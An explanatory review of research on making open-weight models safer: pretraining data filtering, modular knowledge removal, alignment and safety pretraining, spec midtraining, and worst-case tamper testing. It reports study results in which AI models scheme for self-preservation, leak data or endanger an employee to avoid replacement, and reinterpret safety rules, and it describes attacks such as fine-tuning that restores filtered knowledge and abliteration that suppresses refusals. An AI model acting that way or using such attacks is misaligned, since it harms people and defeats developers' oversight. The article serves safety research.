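To test tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. The team estimates that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the best post-training methods it tested, circuit breaking alone and circuit breaking combined with adversarial training. It did not test TAR, because TAR takes a lot of compute and earlier testers had found that it damages models.

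After thousands of steps of harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the filtered models also showed no more knowledge of the filtered subject than before, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a filtered base model for customer service is therefore unlikely to restore the knowledge by accident, whereas it might accidentally undo refusal training. One kind of attack, altering the models' internal signals, noticeably raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in version. The team suspects that the models had learned general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

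In the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, Stephen Casper said the filtered model had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training. In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues are more careful, noting that 10,000 steps of further training is not a large amount in absolute terms, since an attacker needs few resources to run more. Those steps used 300 million tokens, about one for every 1,800 in the model's pretraining.

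O'Brien and colleagues expect the attacker's main difficulty to be data. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and the team thinks collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Dangerous material may be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. But the team says nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how much a model gains from it.

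### What a filter misses and what it discards

A filter makes two kinds of error. Its recall is the share of hazardous text it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless text it removes by mistake. Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the size of Prelude 9B's training run, of which 0.05% is hazardous, and a filter with 95% recall and a 4% false positive rate. (These rates are made up for illustration.)

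| Part of the corpus | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Hazardous (0.05% of 10 trillion) | 5 billion |
| Hazardous and caught (95%) | 4.75 billion |
| Hazardous and missed (5%) | 250 million |
| Harmless | 9.995 trillion |
| Harmless and discarded (4%) | about 400 billion |

Despite the filter's apparent accuracy, only about 1.2% of what it discards is hazardous, because hazardous text is so rare. It also leaves 250 million hazardous tokens in the corpus, nearly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their models. The two amounts are not equivalent, because the attack used a concentrated set of scientific papers after pretraining, while the missed tokens would be scattered through more than nine trillion others. It is uncertain how much a model learns from these scattered tokens, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more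 thorough filtering.

A second stage can recover much of the harmless text. If a classifier restored nine in ten of the wrongly flagged tokens, the loss of harmless text would fall from 400 billion tokens to 40 billion. But if it also wrongly cleared 2% of the hazardous tokens that the first stage had caught, the hazardous text left in the training data would grow from 250 million tokens to 345 million. O'Brien and colleagues chose to accept more false positives to miss less hazardous text.

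Mistaken removals won't be spread evenly over the corpus. The text that a biological weapons filter removes by mistake is mostly ordinary biology, so a 4% loss overall could be a much larger loss in that field. An English keyword list will also miss the same material in Chinese or Russian. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may not discover that a filter is bad until the end of a long training run.

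### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried a broader filter at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, and drew on a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents.

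They compared six ways of spotting harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document. They scored each method by F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

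When the team added a prompted classifier as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause was the test documents, which were written by language models and look different from real training documents. F1 also depends on how common harmful documents are in the test set. A high score on a set with many of them is weak evidence of high precision in a corpus where they are one in thousands, as the arithmetic above shows.

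At the chosen threshold, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering reduced the margin over chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% relative reduction Chen and colleagues report. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, natural science, code, prose or mathematics, although the mathematics results were noisy.

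The unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons, so the experiment is better evidence that filtering can do little harm to other abilities than that it can keep a model from gaining substantial weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back, and they recommend that others do.

### Filtering single tokens

Filters that judge whole documents work badly when only part of a document is hazardous. If a long article on another subject contains two hazardous sentences, the developer has to keep them or lose the article. Keeping them is risky because a model can learn a surprising amount from short fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* as a reason to filter individual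 tokens.

They chose medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of related biology, and tried two methods. In the first, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces each flagged token, so the model never sees it.

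They trained models of 521 million parameters with filters of varying strictness, which removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, models kept more of their ability in biology when tokens were filtered than when whole documents were. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared each with unfiltered ones. The largest model trained with placeholders for the removed tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better in larger models.

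The large models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. They also resisted adversarial fine-tuning ten times better than a leading unlearning method. Rathi and Radford found that, with enough pretraining compute, a developer can make up for imperfect labels by having a poor classifier flag more text, though this also removes more harmless text.

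People who build on a filtered base model may want to add refusal training later. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. In contrast, earlier studies of toxic text had found that models trained on less of it were harder to teach to respond properly to toxic requests, perhaps because a model has to recognise something to refuse it.

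O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that the difference depends on how much precise knowledge a task needs. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request needs none, so a model can do it without having seen many examples. A technical method consists of exact facts that appear in few documents, and a model that never read them cannot easily replace them. The wider record fits this hypothesis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has also done badly on niche scientific topics, and that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect. For values and behaviour, developers may do better to add documents than to remove them.

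### Deleting the knowledge after training

Filtering the pretraining data produces one model, which lacks the dangerous knowledge. If a vetted biosecurity laboratory needs that knowledge, the developer has to train a second model on the full data, and separate versions for several subjects multiply the cost. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for getting many versions from one training run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, a technology company, and developed GRAM with Anthropic.

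A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM adds a small extra module to each of these blocks for every dual-use subject, meaning a subject with both good and harmful uses. The output of the enlarged block is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the signal coming into the block and E₁ is the ordinary "core" block. Each other E is one subject's module, and each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Training then goes as follows:

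1. The developer labels each batch of text as general or as belonging to one of the dual-use subjects.
2. When a batch is on virology, the core and the virology module work together to predict the text. The training update always changes the virology module, but it changes the rest of the network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). This is the "gradient routing" in the name, a gradient being the correction that training sends back through the network.
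3. When a batch is general text, the update changes the core. In a fifth of these batches one randomly chosen module also takes part, so that the core learns to work whether or not modules are attached.
4. Modules for other subjects stay off and learn nothing from the batch.
5. After training, the developer deletes the modules it doesn't want to release.

Training the shared weights on dual-use text more often makes the model better at the subject while the module is attached, but the model retains more of that knowledge after the module is removed.

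Roland and colleagues measure a model's ability in a subject with a compute ratio. They find the training step at which an ordinary model predicted the subject's text as well as the tested model does, then divide that step by the total number of steps in the ordinary model's training. A ratio of 1 means the tested model does as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

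The first test of GRAM used a model of 26 million parameters, trained on two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. With a topic's module attached, GRAM reached a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained on data that excluded the other special topics. For one topic, stories about deadlines, the ratio was 0.61 without the module, and filtering gave 0.65.

In the more realistic test, the team trained models of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched filtering on the general text and on the kept and removed subjects, but needed one training run instead of five. Both methods remained effective after the team fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from the removed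 subjects, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect.

GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data, the filter treated the unlabelled text as harmless, so the model still learned the forbidden subjects and reached a ratio of 0.85 on them. With GRAM the ratio was 0.60. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. Real corpora are never perfectly labelled, so this could be GRAM's most useful property, if it also holds when labels are missing less randomly.

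The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, and fine-tuning closed less of the gap. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size. The team ran the 2-billion and 5-billion models only once each, and GRAM's score on the kept subject was an outlier at the largest size.

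Roland and colleagues suggest deleting the dual-use modules before publishing the weights. The developer could keep the full model for vetted users, but would have to guard the modules closely, because switching one back on restores the ability up to the level of an ordinary model. In a simpler method, which did about as well in most of their tests, the developer trains a base model on filtered data and then teaches each subject to a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The developer could publish the base model and keep the adapters private, though the adapters interfered with each other when the team used several at once.

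Several things stand between these results and a real release:

- The fine-tuning test used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-supplied attacker to recover part of the ability, even from a filtered model.
- A ratio of 0.6 is far from zero. Much of what it takes to predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which every model learns, so the measure cannot establish how much dangerous knowledge remains.
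- Nobody yet knows whether instruction tuning preserves the separation or erodes it. People who build on a published base model will almost always do some.
- Where a dangerous skill overlaps heavily with a useful one, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

In a post accompanying the paper, Roland and colleagues call the research preliminary and say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

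### Knowledge from the prompt or a search

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 scientific abstracts from the forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. The filtered models did badly when they saw only the question and well when they also saw the abstract. Since many AI products can search the web, a model that lacks a fact may be able to look it up.

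Circuit breaking covered this gap. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, because the method disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. But no combination of defences held up when the model was both fine-tuned and given abstracts in the prompt. A developer that publishes a base model without further training gets this extra protection only if it adds circuit breaking before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

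The seriousness of the gap depends on how much a model helps someone who already has the documents. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued that it added little, since a person with a search tool could read the same pages. O'Brien (2026), the lead author, has since changed his mind. He writes that the argument fitted the chatbots of summer 2025, but that by autumn 2026 AI agents that automated his experiments were helping him enormously, although he knows how to code. An agent that can plan, troubleshoot and carry out steps is useful to someone who has the documents but not the skill.

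O'Brien also worries that the original paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and that companies now treat it as a complete solution. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model from learning the subject in later training and from reasoning about it when someone supplies the text. He believes this needs new science more than larger versions of known methods. One person replied that they had seen little from open-model developers about data filtering and asked which companies he meant.

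### Whether a stronger model could work it out

A person replying to an earlier post by O'Brien objected that a model never trained on text about a weapon may still have learned the physics and chemistry behind it, and could work out the design if someone described the effect they wanted without naming the device. Preventing that would mean removing basic science or weakening the model's general reasoning, which are what make it useful. Another person argued more bluntly that a model so easily kept ignorant cannot be very smart.

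Casper and colleagues cite studies in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of information in their training data. They list as an open problem whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has correctly approved. The filtering studies don't settle this, because they mostly measured whether models could recall facts or predict text, not whether they could work out a method from first principles. O'Brien and colleagues' models also had only 6.9 billion parameters, and a much larger model might be better at such reasoning.

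The finding that filtering improves with scale comes from comparing each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms their bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than their smaller ones. A published model's usefulness for building a weapon depends on its absolute ability, so a filtered model could fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still be more dangerous than any earlier model. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

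### Hacking skills and ordinary coding

Cybersecurity is a hard case for filtering. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as understanding and repairing it, and open-weight developers promote their models largely for their coding ability. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence. O'Brien has said that separating the two is plausibly difficult, and that he had thought the same about biology. GRAM's tests do not resolve this, because the cybersecurity module was trained on research papers and the code module on Lisp.

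Chinese developers have nevertheless begun to filter cyber material from their largest open models, while their government is proposing export controls on AI hacking tools. In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills.

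Moonshot also trained a similar version without these measures. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the filtered one 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had already tested K3. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive work.

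The effect may have been modest because Moonshot filtered only the later training data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says that Moonshot removed cyber material from the midtraining data and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but does not mention the main pretraining corpus. If Moonshot did not filter that corpus, K3.1 Pro still learned whatever it contained about hacking and missed only the later practice. Another possible explanation is that hacking ability is entangled with programming ability, so a model this good at programming may be able to find flaws without special training. The two scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. In either case, other people can give the model the missing practice by fine-tuning it.

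Tencent released its open model Hy4 on 4 November. The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, leaving what it called "defensive" content. But defenders use reverse engineering to analyse malicious software, and companies pay for penetration tests of their own systems, so the filter also removes knowledge that security teams need. The article doesn't give scores with and without the filter, so Tencent's claim is harder to assess than Moonshot's.

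Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent Alibaba models also have weaker offensive and stronger defensive abilities. They quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, who says removing offensive material balances cost and effectiveness well but is "not perfect". Unlike Moonshot and Tencent, Alibaba announced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, so nobody outside the company can download the full version and train the missing skills back in.

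## Teaching values during pretraining

Filtering limits what a base model learns but has little effect on how the model uses what it does learn. A base model has no fixed character, but it assigns higher probability to some continuations of a text than to others. If the text is a story about an AI assistant facing shutdown, the stories in the training data affect whether the assistant is likely to accept this or start scheming. A developer can choose or write some of that data to give the model certain tendencies before post-training, and anyone who downloads the base model gets those tendencies too.

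Since 2025, several research groups have shown that teaching a model values during pretraining works on ordinary tests. There is much less evidence that those values last when someone tries to remove them, which is the harder test for published weights.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

The web has a lot of text about AI that deceives or overthrows people, from science fiction to safety research. A model trained on it may learn to predict that AI assistants behave this way, and then act the same way when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls this self-fulfilling misalignment and tests it in a controlled experiment. It measures a model's "alignment prior", the mix of good and bad behaviour the model shows when a prompt gives it a particular role.

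For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 short scenarios based on AI safety articles, podcasts and a textbook. Each addresses the model as an AI and offers two actions. The bad action is tempting because it would help the AI survive, gain resources or protect its goals. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make the successor follow the developers' specification or secretly serve the AI's own aims.

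Other models then wrote training documents for the 2,671 questions that were based on articles and podcasts. For each question, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI makes the good choice in a similar situation, and about as many in which it makes the bad one. The documents included research papers, news stories, lectures and science fiction. The researchers generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, to check whether the effect spread beyond the scenarios in the training data.

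The researchers trained four main models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered by keyword to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI behaving well for one model and badly for the other. All four then received the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. In further versions, the researchers added the documents about AI only during midtraining (the last 9% of base training) or in a short extra stage after it (the last 1%).

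The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the questions based on articles and podcasts. The last column is for post-trained models whose system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Synthetic documents | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| None, and AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
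| Good behaviour, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good behaviour, after midtraining only | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour, after midtraining only | 74% | 46% | 43% |

Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones. On the textbook questions, the good documents cut the base model's rate of misaligned answers from 40% to 6%, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But the documents covered the same kinds of dilemma as the test, and when Tice and colleagues used fiction about kind and loyal AI companions instead, the effect was much weaker.

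A model trained on documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining behaved better after post-training than a model trained on none, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly. When the same kind of documents came at the very end of pretraining, the bad behaviour they caused persisted after post-training.

### How much the last 10% achieves

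Tice and colleagues conclude that adding documents only in the last 10% of base training (midtraining) captures most of the benefit. This holds for the base models, where late documents worked better than documents spread throughout. After post-training, the model given documents only in midtraining kept about half of the full improvement without a system prompt and about four-fifths with one. Adding documents in the short stage after midtraining preserved at least nine-tenths in both cases. That stage used a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The researchers can't explain this pattern, and they trained each model only once.

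The practical gain is large even if the exact share is uncertain. One full training run cost the researchers about $35,000, and a frontier model costs far more. A developer that can add the documents late can try several versions on one finished checkpoint, and can see what the base model is like before deciding what to teach it.

Training on the documents made the models modestly less capable. Average scores on seven standard tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Some scores fell further; for example, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55% in the model trained on the documents throughout.

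Better post-training might achieve a similar result without the documents. On the same questions, two ordinary open models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the bad action 17% and 15% of the time after their own post-training, close to the 13% for the best model in the table without a system prompt. The OLMo models had seen more data, so the comparison isn't exact. Tice and colleagues used safety examples that mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. They say it is an open question whether the documents' effect would survive heavier post-training. A model's choice between two written options is also weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools.

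### Rewriting harmful text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, aimed at a different disposition, the tendency to go along with harmful requests. They rated web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 and then changed the harmful part of the corpus in four ways:

- A language model rewrote moderately harmful pages so that they explained the harm. A page displaying a postcard of the 1920 Duluth lynchings became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened and why it was wrong.
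- The worst pages became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker politely declines and gives a reason.
- Those dialogues in turn became articles on moral questions, written like ordinary educational web pages.
- In harmful text that remained, the team scattered a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content", so that the model would learn to associate the marker with such text.

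Researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without safety pretraining, then tested the base versions by rewriting harmful requests as unfinished text. The ordinary base model completed 44% of them harmfully and the safety-pretrained one 11%, so the difference existed before any post-training.

After instruction tuning that included refusals, every model's rate was close to zero. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school-level maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The ordinary model's rate rose to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's was 8.4%. When they added the marker only during instruction tuning, the rate after the maths training was about 30%.

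They also added the parts of the recipe one at a time, measuring the rate after the maths training at each step. A model trained only on text rated harmless did worse than the ordinary model, at 43.8%, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise what to refuse. The rate fell to 33.6% after they added the rewritten pages, to 25.1% after the refusal dialogues, to 20.0% after the moral articles, and to about 8% after the markers.

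Whoever runs the model can also use the markers to filter its output. At each step, the software looks ahead and drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to a marker. Open release weakens this safeguard because anyone with a downloaded copy can leave the filter off.

Maini and colleagues changed the data from the first token. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether that was necessary. They trained four models of the same kind on 600 billion tokens each. Three received the safety material from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and saw only harmless text before that point. The fourth saw only harmless text throughout. With ordinary sampling, the base models given the material after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on harmless text was the least safe. After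 the maths fine-tuning, starting at 20% worked best. But when the software used the markers to steer the output, starting from the beginning worked best.

Starting earlier also means using more safety material in total, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But more material did not always make the model safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. Like the results on AI stories, this gives a developer some freedom to settle the question after pretraining has begun.

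### Explaining the rules before showing examples

Some developers write a long document, often called a model spec or constitution, that describes how their model should behave. They usually teach it through examples of good conduct, but the same example can fit several principles. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, adds an earlier stage that trains the model on synthetic documents discussing the spec and the reasons behind it.

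In their simplest demonstration, they wrote one spec that explained a preference for cream cheese over Brie by the value of affordability, and another that explained it by attachment to American culture. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on the documents for each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats about cheese. The model trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

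They then tested the extra stage on a more serious problem. The model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. When the extra stage was followed by fine-tuning on ordinary one-question chats, the average rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, a method based on one from OpenAI, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

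Much of the gain from the extra stage was that Li and colleagues needed only a tenth to a sixtieth as many examples for the same result. On Qwen3-32B, the reasoning-based method caught up when they raised the number of examples to 80,000, and both methods approached zero.

The most important result for someone publishing a base model is that neither stage alone came close to these figures. A base model released after the document stage but before the fine-tuning would have a leaning that mostly takes effect once someone fine-tunes it on the right examples. A careful company building on the model could do that fine-tuning. It could also run the document stage itself, as the cheese experiment did with a base model that Meta had already published.

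### Tests against deliberate removal

Because these methods act early, their effects might be harder to undo than those of refusal training. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, expresses this hope about alignment pretraining: "Not impossible, but harder." The tests so far don't support much confidence that the effects are harder to undo.

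Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of harmless quiz questions and Python code, and each model's rate of bad choices stayed about the same. They also fine-tuned the four main models on subtly bad medical advice, reckless financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. This happened in all four models, and the good documents gave no consistent protection. After the financial training, the model that had seen those documents was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it recommended absolute censorship. Tice and colleagues did not try fine-tuning aimed directly at reversing the model's values, but data with a much narrower purpose was enough to override them.

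Two later studies tampered with the models from Safety Pretraining. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) suppressed the internal signal most associated with refusing while the model ran, without further training. They gave ten models 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with and without this change, and had ChatGPT-5 judge whether each reply was a refusal. The model trained with the full recipe still refused most harmful prompts after the change, and its refusal rate fell the least among the safety-pretrained versions. The version trained on rewritten pages but without refusal dialogues or markers had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before the change, but answered many of them afterward.

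This is the best evidence that values taught in pretraining can resist tampering, but it is limited. The researchers tested one simple way of suppressing refusals, using a small model and 50 harmful prompts, and counted refusals without measuring how useful the remaining answers were. One of them, Sachin Goyal, also helped develop Safety Pretraining, so the test is not fully independent. Qwen3, an ordinary model, also refused no less often after the same treatment, so resisting it doesn't require safety pretraining.

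O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, for about 1,200 steps. One was a post-trained baseline, and the other was a version whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. Versions of the filtered model were only slightly more resistant on average, and they were substantially easier to manipulate with a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers. The filtered model lacked the refusal dialogues and moral articles that had helped most in the original study, and nobody has yet reported how well the full recipe resists harmful fine-tuning.

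There is no evidence either way for Model Spec Midtraining. Li and colleagues' announcement of the method reports no tests of harmful fine-tuning, of suppressed refusals, or of harmless fine-tuning after the alignment stage.

### Why knowledge stays out longer than values

The same group's biology filter held up much better, even after 10,000 steps of training on hazardous papers. The two experiments used different measures and models of different sizes, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that results from such small models carry over to large ones. But the contrast fits their hypothesis that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for dispositions.

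An attacker who wants virology knowledge from a model whose training data was filtered has to supply that knowledge, but an attacker who wants a model to stop refusing only has to make responses it can already produce more likely. Qi and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to do this to Llama-2-7b-Chat.

The late-stage results support the same conclusion. If a developer can install a leaning with the last billion tokens of base training, someone with the weights can probably install the opposite one with a similar amount of training. Tice and colleagues installed a bad leaning in an ordinary model by training it on documents about badly behaved AI at the end of training, but they did not try this on a model that already had the good leaning. For now, a developer can reasonably count on values taught in pretraining to reduce accidental damage from benign fine-tuning, but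 the evidence does not justify counting on them against someone who wants to remove them.

### Whether a capable model will work it out anyway

The objection that a capable model will work out what its developer withheld applies to values as well as knowledge. A model trained on no text about AI deceiving its overseers may still infer that deception would help it reach a goal. This is a serious problem for any plan that depends on hiding examples of bad behaviour.

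This problem is smaller for the methods that worked best, because their training data still includes the bad option. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and their main model was also trained on the web's usual stories about dangerous AI. Filtering out those stories while still adding the good documents lowered the base model's rate from 9% to 4%, but most of the difference disappeared after post-training. Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages also keep the facts but present them differently.

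Li and colleagues also compared different specs for teaching values to Qwen2.5. When the spec was a bare list of rules, the model's reasoning reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%. A model seems less likely to reinterpret a rule in this way if it has learned why the rule exists.

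A much more capable model might work out reasons to abandon the values its developer taught it, and these experiments don't settle whether it would. The largest models tested had 32 billion parameters, and the scenarios were ones their designers had thought of. Tice and colleagues do see a place for filtering particular technical material, such as detailed discussion of how overseers monitor a model's written reasoning. A filter has a better chance of keeping this material out because it is knowledge.

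### Whether a base model should stay neutral

People who build on base models often want one without a developer's opinions in it. A company making a fiction-writing tool needs a model that can write convincing villains, and a researcher studying how models acquire values needs a model whose values nobody has deliberately shaped. Values taught during pretraining could interfere with both uses, and the developer would also have to decide whose values to teach.

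An ordinary base model isn't neutral either. It chose the bad action in 45% of Tice and colleagues' scenarios, compared with 31% for the model that had read little about AI, so web text had given it a leaning that nobody chose. The good documents in that study also changed little beyond the behaviour they targeted, and the base models' scores on standard personality traits such as openness and extraversion barely changed. Maini and colleagues tested whether safety pretraining made models too cautious with 300 harmless requests on touchy subjects, and found no loss of helpfulness.

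These replies address only part of the complaint. The studies did not test whether the models write worse villains or are harder to adapt to a different set of values. The drop in some ability scores hurts everyone who builds on the model, including people with no interest in its values. The easier it is for a legitimate developer to change the values taught during pretraining, the less protection they give against a malicious developer.

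A developer that adds its documents late can avoid much of this conflict by publishing two checkpoints, one from just before the documents and one from just after. Ant Group already publishes its Ling-3.0 models from before and after midtraining, for other reasons. Researchers could use the earlier checkpoint and compare it with the later one to measure what the documents changed, while a company that wants a safer start could use the later one. The drawback is that anyone could also choose the version without the added values.

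## Testing the worst case before release

Developers usually test a model in the form they are about to publish, but once the weights are public, some people will remove the refusals, and a few may train the model further in the most concerning subjects. A worst-case evaluation measures what these modified models can do.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI criticise the developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, for estimating harm from how often the published model refused unsafe requests. They developed a different procedure for gpt-oss.

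Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. However many prompts testers try, they cover only a tiny fraction, so the model's worst possible answer is at least as bad as the worst one they find. Che and colleagues suggest treating a model the way engineers treat a building, which must withstand several times the expected load.

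Researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to remove hazardous biology knowledge, then tried to recover it with five kinds of prompt attack and six of tampering. One method, ELM, cut the model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 70% to 24%, about the score expected from guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 38%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 71%. A developer that tested only with prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone.

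### The procedure

A worst-case evaluation has four steps:

1. Choose the risk domains. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a modest amount of extra training was unlikely to get it there.
2. Measure the model as it is. Testers record how often it refuses and how much it knows, using questions that do not trigger refusals for the second measurement.
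3. Remove the safeguards, then strengthen the risky abilities, and measure again after each change. Separate scores let testers distinguish abilities that refusals had hidden from abilities that further training added.
4. Compare the results with models that people can already use, and with human experts where scores exist.

Testers also have to decide which attackers to imitate. Someone with a rented GPU can remove refusals in an afternoon, but substantially improving a model's laboratory skills takes data, expertise and money. A result means little unless the developer states which kind of attacker the test covers.

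### Why a base model can look harmless

Testers who ask a base model direct questions in the second step will get misleading results. The model may continue the text of a harmful question instead of answering it, as in the capital-of-France example, and a developer could mistake that for a safeguard.

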